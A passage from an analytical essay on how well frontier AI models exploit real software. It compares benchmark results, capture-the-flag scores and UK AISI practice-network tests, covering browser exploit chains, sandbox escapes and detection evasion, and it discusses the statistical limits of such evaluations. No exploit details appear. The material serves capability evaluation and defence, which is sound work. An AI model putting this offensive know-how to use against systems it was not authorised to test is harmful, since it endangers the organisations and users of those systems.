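The researchers then worked with the model to make the attacks more serious. One became a web page that could read data belonging to another site, such as the visitor's bank. Another combined the first stage with a sandbox escape and an operating system flaw, so that visiting the page would give the attacker control at the deepest level of the computer. One browser exploit chained four vulnerabilities. Elsewhere in the post, Carlini and colleagues list a browser-sandbox escape among the exploits the model wrote autonomously, so it isn't clear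 how much the humans contributed. The researchers withheld the details because the flaws were still unpatched.

The model also found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them that way. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. The model's successful attacks on Linux started from an ordinary user's account on the machine.

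In September, OpenAI reported a full browser compromise with less human involvement. Experts supervised this test of GPT-6 Astra but could not offer ideas. The model had the browser's source code, web access and up to 64 agents working in parallel. After 29 hours it had a chain of exploits that ran code outside the sandbox. The experts then discovered that the build they had given it lacked some of the defences in the released product. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours.

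The mistake with the build produced a useful comparison, because the model and the browser stayed the same while the defences changed. Astra took 29 hours to build an attack without the missing defences, and another 12 to adapt it once they were added. The 12 hours probably understate how much the defences slow an attack, because Astra might have needed longer if they had been there from the beginning. OpenAI doesn't identify which defences were missing.

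Neither company gives a success rate for attacks on complete browsers, so these results show only that the models can succeed, not how often. Irregular did not see Astra beat any fully hardened target, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's result. Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "fully hardened" than OpenAI did, or given the model less time.

### Size or defence?

The QuickJS and browser results differ in at least three ways that could make the browser task harder: the size of the program, its defences, and the flaws available to the attacker. The benchmark *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these because testers can switch defences on and off while keeping everything else the same. The testers first ran seven models on 898 tasks with the defences off, then turned the defences on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

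The table compares four of the models on ordinary programs, such as video and encryption software, and on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Each percentage is a share of all tasks of that kind.

| Model | Ordinary programs, defences off (520 tasks) | V8, defences off (185 tasks) | V8, defences on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 107 (21%) | 38 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (14%) | 27 (15%) | 3 |
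| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7%) | 15 (8%) | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 0 |

Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than the ordinary programs, which are more self-contained. The models succeeded on fewer V8 tasks, but there were also far fewer of them, and the three strongest models succeeded on about the same share of V8 tasks as of the rest. This doesn't prove that size is irrelevant, because the two sets contain different flaws. In V8, for example, the models succeeded more often on flaws that people had reported than on those that automated tools had found. Still, V8's size and complexity didn't hinder the best models as much as the QuickJS caveat would suggest.

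With the defences on, Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 V8 exploits, GPT-5.5 kept 3 of 27, and GPT-5.4 lost all 15. These drops somewhat exaggerate the effect of the defences, because the researchers reran only tasks that a model had already solved, and some of those first successes were probably lucky. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks would solve about ten, and would solve only about five of those ten on a second try even if nothing had changed. Measuring how much of the drop is luck would require a second run with the defences off, but luck alone is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.4 went from 15 to zero. Even with the defences on, the test covers only the engine, without the sandbox that the browser puts around it.

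Defences explain much of the gap between an engine and a complete browser, but they can't explain why Opus 4.5 succeeded on QuickJS and failed on Firefox's engine. The Firefox test had the sandbox removed, while every QuickJS scenario had at least some standard protections switched on. The difference in size may have contributed, but the flaws probably mattered as well. When Anthropic removed two bugs from the Firefox test, Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell from 72% to 4%, even though the engine was the same size.

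If that reading is right, the caveat that engines are ten times larger emphasizes the wrong difference. Testers would learn more about browsers by keeping QuickJS and varying the flaws and the layers around it than by moving to a program ten times its size with one convenient flaw and no browser around it.

### The forecast against the record

Heelan's forecast was right about the direction. In January, models could exploit a small interpreter, and by April their successors could exploit the large engines and complete browsers. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically for this, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. That is what one would expect if small and large targets require similar skills.

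The timing was much harder to predict from the QuickJS results. The forecast's "now" was wrong for Opus 4.5, at least on Anthropic's budget. "The near future" meant eleven weeks for attacks with some human help, and under eight months for a full compromise without human ideas. Anyone judging the forecast on 6 March, with two successes in about 350 runs, could reasonably have concluded that QuickJS results don't carry over to a browser, but that conclusion was out of date a month later. This one interval isn't much of a guide to the next either, because it depended on when the companies happened to finish and test new models.

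Costs of tens of dollars a run also poorly predicted what it would cost to attack a browser. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* describes how Claude Opus built an exploit for the copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. That copy was nine major versions out of date, and the attacker started from a known flaw. Even so, the work took a week, $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of human help when the model got stuck. The fees alone were about 15 times what Heelan spent on the hardest QuickJS scenario.

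Browser makers try to make exploits expensive because they don't expect to make them impossible. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, says Mozilla aimed to make exploits so expensive that only someone with a "functionally unlimited" budget could afford one. Carlini and colleagues think models will weaken the defences that only make an attack tedious, because a model can work through the tedious steps quickly and cheaply. Defences that force the attacker to find another flaw should hold up better.

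Astra's browser attack fits Heelan's prediction that computing power would replace hackers, since no human supplied ideas. But the attack used 64 agents over 41 hours, or up to 2,600 agent-hours, compared with about 12 for the hardest QuickJS scenario. Part of the difference is that Astra had to find its own flaws, while Heelan's agents started with one.

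## Do capture-the-flag scores track success against real software?

Heelan had to extrapolate to browsers from one small program. Capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles allow a broader comparison because many models have attempted the same puzzles, and some of those models have also attacked real software. When models differ widely in strength, CTF scores rank them in mostly the same order as results on real software do. The strongest models of 2026 score close to 100% on the older puzzle sets, and those scores barely predict which model can break into a real program.

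### From 10% to a perfect score

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 puzzles from four professional-level contests. The puzzles cover six areas, including web security, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). *Cybench* measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

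Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models. Without hints, the models solved no puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Most attempts at the other puzzles succeeded, so human solving time predicted difficulty for the models well. They argued that carefully chosen CTFs can serve as "effective proxies for real-world hacking", and they meant their set of puzzles to stay relevant for years.

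Cybench was useful for measuring frontier models for about twenty months. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most of the rise in the second half of 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved every puzzle it attempted in all ten tries, though Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 for technical reasons. Anthropic's system card gives scores of 0.89 for Opus 4.5, 0.96 for Sonnet 4.6, and 1.00 for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Some of Anthropic's earlier scores were too low because its grader had marked some correct answers as wrong. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about frontier models, and was considering whether to keep reporting capture-the-flag results at all.

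### Two perfect scores

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tied on Cybench, but their scores on real software were far apart. One test that separated them was *CyberGym* (2025), a set of 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The model gets a project's code and a written description of a flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it, which is easier than writing an exploit. When the benchmark came out in June 2025, the best systems triggered only about 20% of the flaws.

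| Model | Cybench | CyberGym | Firefox's engine, full exploit | ExploitGym, defences off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 65% | about 0% | not tested |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 67% | 0.8% | 15 of 898 |
| Mythos Preview | 100% | 83% | 72.4% | 157 of 898 |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the two models with perfect scores, differed by 16 percentage points in how often they triggered flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded at writing exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym and about ninety times as often on Firefox's engine. When Wang and colleagues switched on the standard defences in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview still solved 45 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved none.

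Part of the difference is persistence. Wang and colleagues gave both models up to six hours per task. Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its exploits within 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new ones well after two hours. A set of puzzles that both models can finish doesn't reveal this difference in persistence.

Every column in the table puts the models in the same order. But there are only three models, all from one company, and general progress from one release to the next could explain the agreement.

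ExploitGym scores can also be misleading. Opus 4.7, which is newer than Opus 4.6, solved only 7 tasks, often because it dismissed a flaw as unusable early on and stopped. The scoring rule also widens the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They captured 226 and 210 flags, but their official scores are 157 and 120 because only exploits of the supplied flaw count. That rule makes sense for measuring one skill, but a criminal could use any flaw that works.

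### What a ceiling hides

Suppose a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between its skill s and the task's difficulty d:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

One model has a skill of 5 and another has a skill of 8. On easy puzzles with a difficulty of 0, the weaker model succeeds 99.3% of the time and the stronger one 99.97%. In 350 attempts, the weaker one would fail about twice and the stronger one probably never. On a real target with a difficulty of 7, they succeed 12% and 73% of the time, a sixfold difference that would barely show up in the puzzle scores.

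This illustration assumes that one skill lies behind both kinds of task. If so, puzzle scores could be a good predictor across all models and a useless one among the best. Statisticians call the weakening of a correlation in a narrow group range restriction. It is the same problem that employers have when they check a hiring test using only the people they hired. The formula is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

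Here r is the correlation across the full range of models, r′ is the correlation in the narrow group, and u is the spread of puzzle scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the full range. If r is 0.8 and the best models' scores are 30% as spread out as those of all models, r′ is 0.24 / √0.4176, or about 0.37. If u is 0.1, r′ falls to about 0.13. A tester who looked only at the best models could easily conclude that puzzle scores have little to do with real ability.

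In principle, a tester could apply the formula in reverse to recover 0.8 from 0.37, but in practice there are too few models to estimate the observed correlation precisely. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.37 runs from about −0.34 to 0.81, which ranges from a moderate negative relation to a strong positive one.

A ceiling is also worse than ordinary range restriction, because no correction can recover the differences between models when they all score 100%. When testers select models with similar skill, the models' results on real targets should also be closer together. In the first example, their spread would shrink to about 65% of its full size (the square root of 0.4176). When models reach a ceiling, their results on real targets can still be far apart. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, but 0.8% and 72% on Firefox's engine.

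*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) showed that partial credit is useful. It tested nine models on the 41 V8 flaws and counted how many times each model reached each stage of an exploit. V8's internal sandbox, which is separate from the browser's own sandbox, stayed on throughout. The table gives each model's best result from three runs per flaw.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | Got past V8's sandbox | Ran its own code |
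| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle stages separate Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview from one another. Haiku 4.5, a small model, looks as good as Mythos Preview on the first stage and as good as Opus 4.7 on the last.

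Even there, success at one stage is only a rough guide to success at the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control more often than GPT-5.5 but never got past the sandbox. The models' ranking also depended on the setup. When Lee and Brumley sent the models reminders partway through a run, GPT-5.5's third-stage count rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini's fell from 16 to 8, at least partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

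### Two OpenAI models, from small tasks to real systems

The most useful comparison of easy and realistic targets involves GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three suites:

- Atomic Challenges are 22 well-scoped tasks, each testing a single skill.
- CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry a long attack through from start to finish.
- FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no suggested route.

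The table adds OpenAI's own results for the same two models, from its system card and from the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
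| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% (34 of 226) | 38% (86 of 226) |
| Sandbox Bench | 5% (1 of 22) | 45% (10 of 22) |

Astra leads Sol in every row, so the small tasks correctly predicted which model would do better on real systems, but not by how much. On simulated networks Astra could gain at most six points, because Sol had already reached 94%. On real systems Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol.

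In the evasion row, both models failed about half the time, so a ceiling can't explain why Astra did no better than the other model. Evasion is probably a separate skill that improved little between the two models, and the FrontierCyber challenges may not require much of it. Adding weaker models to the comparison would not make evasion scores a good predictor of success on those challenges.

The two models' ranking reverses if we count the tasks each solved at least once. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic tasks at least once, while Sol had solved all 22, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Astra succeeded on every attempt in the other two categories, so the two tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks.

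The reversal is weak evidence that Sol was better at anything. Irregular's first report gives Sol averages of 98%, 91% and 56% in the three categories, and its second gives 94%, 85% and 51%, so Irregular apparently reran or rescored the tasks. The two counts may come from different versions of the test. Still, a reader who saw only "22 of 22" and "20 of 22" would have picked the wrong model as more dangerous because of a two-task difference.

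Close scores on small tasks can also reflect similar ability. Sol and the older GPT-5.5 scored within two points of each other in all three Atomic categories, and Irregular considered Sol only slightly stronger overall. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of the real flaws that Sol found. When both models score near the maximum on small tasks, the scores can't show whether the newer model is slightly ahead or far ahead.

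FrontierCyber has weaknesses of its own. Before the runs, Irregular grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Experts evidently predicted poorly which challenges would be difficult for these models, except for the seven Elite ones. "Real systems" are also not always fully defended. In one case Irregular describes, Astra took over a common browser's JavaScript engine with the browser sandbox switched off.

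### Memory or difficulty?

To check whether memorization had inflated Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol scored 5.5%. It attributes Sol's low score partly to a limit on turns, and says Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

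Contamination may not explain all of the fall from 100% to 39%, because the two versions also differ in other ways, including scoring. On the original, the model got full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ended with it running its own code. On the fresh version, OpenAI must have averaged over several attempts or targets, because 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8. If a model succeeds in 39% of independent attempts on every flaw, it will succeed at least once in five attempts on 1 − 0.61⁵, or 92%, of them. The true figure is lower because real attempts tend to fail together, but the change in scoring alone could explain a good part of the drop.

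The fresh version may also be harder. It includes attacks on official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not allow the required kind of attack, which would make a score of 100% impossible.

The ranking stayed the same, and Astra's relative lead over Sol grew, from 100% against 78.5% to 39% against 11.5%. Astra also can't have remembered details of unpublished flaws, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. So memory may have inflated the original score, but it doesn't explain why Astra is better than Sol.

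Testers could separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty by also testing a second model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public. Suppose the newer model scores 80% on old flaws and 40% on new ones, while the older model scores 30% and 20%. The older model has seen neither set, so its drop of one third must be due to difficulty. The same proportional drop would take the newer model from 80% to 53%, and the remaining 13 points would suggest memory. However, a model old enough to have missed V8 flaws from 2024 would probably score zero on both sets.

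There is more evidence on whether agents solve CTF challenges from memory. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of a reused public set of challenges but only 6.3% of those in live contests. The live challenges may have been harder, which could also explain the gap, and OpenAI's comparison has the same problem. Letting an agent search the web raised its score from about 13% to 24%, and several of its flags came from published solutions.

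Milner and colleagues examined the full records of 1,435 attempts by six strong models on four public CTF sets. Depending on the set, only 62% to 87% of the captured flags followed an exploit that was visible in the record. Few of the others were obviously recalled from memory. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of these and recalled nine, under 1% of the 1,056 flags captured. More often, the model obtained the flag from the target without any exploit that the reviewers' method could identify. This kind of audit can detect a memorised flag, but not whether a model carried out a solution it remembered.

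Counting only flags with a visible exploit lowered every model's score by about a fifth, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with the old one. Since all six models lost similar amounts, only models that were already close together can have changed places. This is another reason not to read much into small differences in score.

Private tasks provide the best evidence that the rise in CTF scores was mostly real. Irregular keeps its Atomic tasks secret, so models are unlikely to have seen the solutions. Success on the hard tasks was near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn, at about the time Cybench scores rose sharply. Better agent software contributed to both rises, but contamination is unlikely to explain the one on Irregular's tasks.

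### Flaws that nobody has published

Heldt, Turk and colleagues went further in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), testing models on nonpublic flaws. They used five software environments, including some with flaws they had privately reported but the maintainers had not yet fixed. Seven combinations of model and agent software tried to exploit the flaws, and a program scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Average scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 across the environments and from 0.04 to 0.60 across the combinations.

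On 209 published flaws, three other systems had succeeded in 161, 167 and 201 cases, or 77% to 96%. This doesn't measure how much publication helped, because the models and scoring differed and the attacker also received crash diagnostics on the published flaws. Heldt and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of disclosure from the difficulty of the tasks.

The systems' ranking reversed on the nonpublic flaws, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on public benchmarks. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Anthropic's Opus 5 on both ExploitBench (78.5% against 70%) and ExploitGym (30.3% against 22.0%). On the nonpublic flaws, Opus 5 scored 0.60 and Sol scored 0.13.

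Contamination could produce such a reversal if public solutions had helped Sol more than Opus 5, but nothing in the study shows that they did. The reversal could also come from the agent software, since each model ran in its own company's, or from a particular weakness in Sol that mattered in two or three of the only five environments. The result is a reason to doubt that a lead of eight points on public flaws will carry over to unpublished ones. It is much weaker evidence about large differences, such as the tenfold one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym.

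### The case for keeping the puzzles

CTF scores were an early sign that models were getting better at hacking. Scores on Irregular's hard tasks and Cybench rose in the second half of 2025, several months before Anthropic reported the first working exploits for Firefox's engine. Irregular reasonably concluded at the time that the improvement was real but that models still fell short of fully autonomous intrusions. Anyone who had waited for a model to exploit a browser would have had much less time to prepare.

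The notice was only about direction. When a model reaches a test's ceiling, a harder test is needed to measure how dangerous it is.

CTF puzzles can still identify weak models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models solved between 17% and 27% of the puzzles in Cybench, even with ten attempts at each. A model that fails most of these puzzles is unlikely to break into a hardened browser, and no comparison so far includes a model that did badly on CTFs but well on real software.

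This reassurance depends on how hard the testers tried. Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt once it had cost $3. With that limit, the median model captured the flag in only 36% of Cybench runs. The six models tested included Opus 4.8, a successor to a model that had scored 100% in Anthropic's tests. A developer who saw only a 36% score might have decided that the model was harmless.

Capture-the-flag puzzles can still be hard for AI models. As recently as April 2026, the best model that Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested missed most of the checkpoints in their harder puzzles. New puzzles of that kind would restore some of the spread between models' scores that Cybench has lost, at least for a while.

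### The case against them

Heelan's proposal that developers test models on the Linux kernel or Firefox implies a stricter view. A puzzle score is only weak evidence that a model can exploit hardened software, while an attempt on the software itself shows whether the model can exploit that target. The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview support this view. Tests on Firefox's engine and ExploitGym immediately separated the two models, which further testing on Cybench would not have done.

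*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument, and the agent it describes was winning contests. The paper reports its results in five CTF competitions in 2025. At Neurogrid, the agent captured 41 of 45 flags and won $50,000. In an industrial-systems contest with more than 1,200 teams, it briefly led and finished sixth, even though its developers switched it off halfway through.

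Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that CTFs of this kind now mostly reward speed, and that winning them doesn't guarantee the same effectiveness in the real world. In one of their examples, the agent solved a 400-point reverse engineering challenge in under seven minutes by searching the program's readable text for the word "flag". It found the correct flag with almost no reverse engineering. They want contests in which teams attack each other's systems while defending their own, so that opponents can adapt.

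The developers' evidence for AI dominance is weaker than their rhetoric. All 155 teams at Neurogrid were AI teams, so the agent's victory there isn't evidence that it can beat human experts. In the largest contest, the agent was 22nd among 8,129 teams when its developers stopped it after three hours, and 859th by the end. Because the developers sell the model that powers the agent, they have a reason to play up its victories but no obvious reason to warn that those victories may not carry over to real networks, so the warning is easier to believe.

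*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the published literature and adds that success on individual steps doesn't reliably predict success on a whole attack.

These are good reasons not to rank strong models by their CTF scores or infer from a high score that a model could attack a company. They are weaker reasons to stop giving the puzzles to models that might fail them, because realistic tests are expensive. In Lee and Brumley's study, Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per run, so three runs on each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000. A developer could reasonably skip that expense for a small model that solves only a fifth of Cybench with a generous budget. Running Cybench again on a model that already solves every puzzle would be cheaper than a realistic test but would provide no new information.

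## Do practice networks predict attacks on defended organisations?

A capture-the-flag puzzle ends when the solver retrieves the flag, but an intruder who has broken into one company computer usually still has most of the work to do. Cyber ranges are practice networks that test this remaining work. In April 2026, models occasionally finished an easy range, and by November they finished a hardened one every time. These results are good evidence of what models can do against organisations where nobody watches the network, but much weaker evidence for organisations with a competent security team, because no such team fought back in AISI's ranges or in two tests on live systems.

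### Why AISI moved to ranges

AISI started with capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles because it often gets only a short time with a model before release, and a program can grade a captured flag instantly. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) describes how these puzzles differ from real intrusions. Most run on Linux servers, while company networks also contain Windows machines. The few machines in a puzzle can usually all reach one another, so the solver doesn't have to plan a route between them. Puzzles also have few false trails and little of the slow exploration a real intrusion needs, because it would bore human players. Ghanem said that avoiding detection by a monitoring system was probably the first skill to check, and that puzzles almost never test it.

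The AI Security Institute's puzzles have since become too easy as well. The suite has four levels, the highest for specialists with at least ten years' experience. The institute reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight cap of 2.5 million tokens. Each would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more.

The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate attack, is longer than any of the puzzles. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The network has roughly 20 machines in four sections, and each run could use up to 100 million tokens. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

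| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | never |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | never |

The two versions of Mythos Preview are checkpoints, copies of one model saved at different points in its development. AISI first reported two completions for GPT-5.5 and later three.

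### Puzzle scores against range results

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives four models' scores on AISI's expert-level puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. The two highest scorers were also the only models that had finished the practice network The Last Ones by then.

GPT-5.5 scored higher on the puzzles and Mythos Preview initially did better on the range, but both leads are too small to mean anything. All four puzzle scores are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If that was the design, GPT-5.5 led by 3 successful attempts out of 105. On the range, Mythos Preview led by one completion until AISI raised GPT-5.5's count to match.

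Ten runs are too few to compare models precisely. A model that finishes three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). The newer Mythos checkpoint finished six times and the older one three, but even that difference could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but the stronger evidence is that it also finished Cooling Tower.

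The gap between the top two models and those below them is more convincing. The first Mythos checkpoint and GPT-5.5 together finished 6 of 20 runs, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 finished none of 20 (p = 0.02). The top two also completed more steps than Opus 4.6. The AI Security Institute reports an average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reports about 22 for GPT-5.5.

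Two models with freely downloadable weights did worse on the range than their puzzle scores suggested. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the puzzles at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps, then stalled and got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the puzzles but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

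Both models got less far through the practice networks than their puzzle scores suggested. We would expect this if long attacks need an ability to plan and persist that short puzzles don't measure. AISI is more cautious, because it has few practice networks and can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for one particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

### Zero Energy

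In April, AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It then built Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The corporate, management and research parts of the network have separate systems of Windows accounts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run software that looks for malicious activity.

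The Last Ones contains a sequence of weaknesses that its designers planted for the attacker to find. Zero Energy has no planted route, so nobody knew in advance that an attack was possible. The models had one goal, to take administrative control of the research systems, and received no advice on how to do it. They started without login details or internet access.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
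| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed runs that succeeded | none | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Thesis9 points out that the five months are not an estimate of how long a human attacker would need. Without that estimate, it is hard to judge how difficult the network is.

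AISI was struck that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. One likely reason is that those ranges didn't require it, since a model could follow their planted routes with known techniques.

### What Zero Energy left out

Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, investigated alerts, disconnected machines or changed passwords. This is the most important limitation, because a 15-hour attack gives a team many chances to notice it. A model that needed 42 hours would usually have to stay hidden through at least one full working day. AISI therefore can't say whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a live network.

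AISI disabled some of the usual Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system, because they worked badly on simulated machines. The attack depended on obtaining a login secret, so disabling them may have made some steps easier. The software updates also dated from before September 2026, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. This is a smaller concern, because many real organisations are more than two months behind on updates.

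The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that accumulates in a real company. Most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins, so Zero Energy is atypical in this respect. It is unclear whether these differences made the network easier or harder to attack than a real one, because a larger network takes longer to explore but has more weak points.

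An error in the router's settings also helped the models. It let them disguise their connections as internal ones and skip the first stage, which was breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold, so the result isn't evidence that they could have broken in from outside. The error doesn't undermine the comparison with The Last Ones, where the model also starts inside the network. AISI plans to test inside and outside starts separately in the next version.

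AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. That was the right choice for measuring ability, but someone with an ordinary account could not expect the same results.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a larger budget or human help could take the models further. The results are a floor for what the models can do on networks like Zero Energy, but not for their success rate against a company with a security team, which could be well below 100%.

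The distinction matters for the Critical designation because one of OpenAI's criteria is the ability to attack "hardened targets" unaided. AISI considers its results to support the designation, and they do if "hardened" refers only to how a network is built. But Zero Energy doesn't qualify as hardened if the target must also have people defending it.

The NCSC warns in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The warning follows fairly directly for a small company with no security staff, because the test's lack of defenders is realistic there. Applying it to a bank with analysts on duty all night requires an assumption about how much those analysts help.

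### Did the weaker network predict the harder one?

Success on The Last Ones correctly indicated that models would soon manage harder networks, but it was a poor guide to how soon. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, and it beat the harder network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Even AISI, which had more information about range results than almost anyone, had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for longer.

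Being able to finish the weaker network, The Last Ones, does not seem to be enough to finish the hardened one, Zero Energy. The ideal evidence would be scores for the same models on both, but GPT-5.6 Sol allows an indirect comparison. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. It could probably finish The Last Ones sometimes, because GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten attempts and Sol was slightly stronger overall in Irregular's tests.

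The argument is indirect because it relies on Irregular's comparison rather than a score for Sol on The Last Ones. The case would be much stronger if Sol finished that network seven times in ten, but if it never finished, Sol would have been too weak for both networks. AISI also notes that Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures do not show that it is incapable of doing so.

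Sol and GPT-6 Astra had average success rates of 27% and 59% on Irregular's ten attack scenarios, a smaller gap than their scores of zero and 100% on Zero Energy. Such an extreme gap is more likely on a single network, because one obstacle that a model can't pass will stop it every time. Averaging over ten scenarios reduces the effect of any one obstacle.

The two Astra models' 23 successes have the same weakness, because they all came from one network, Zero Energy. They show that both models could beat that network reliably. If GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 would put its success rate there above 74% with 95% confidence. But for predicting how the models would do on other hardened networks, the 23 runs count as little more than one observation. Two runs on each of five different networks would have been more informative, though the networks would have taken far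 longer to build.

### Two tests on live systems

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise that tested models against a staging copy of AISI's own research platform. The copy runs on Amazon's cloud service and has the same defences as the version researchers use. Nobody planted flaws in it. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

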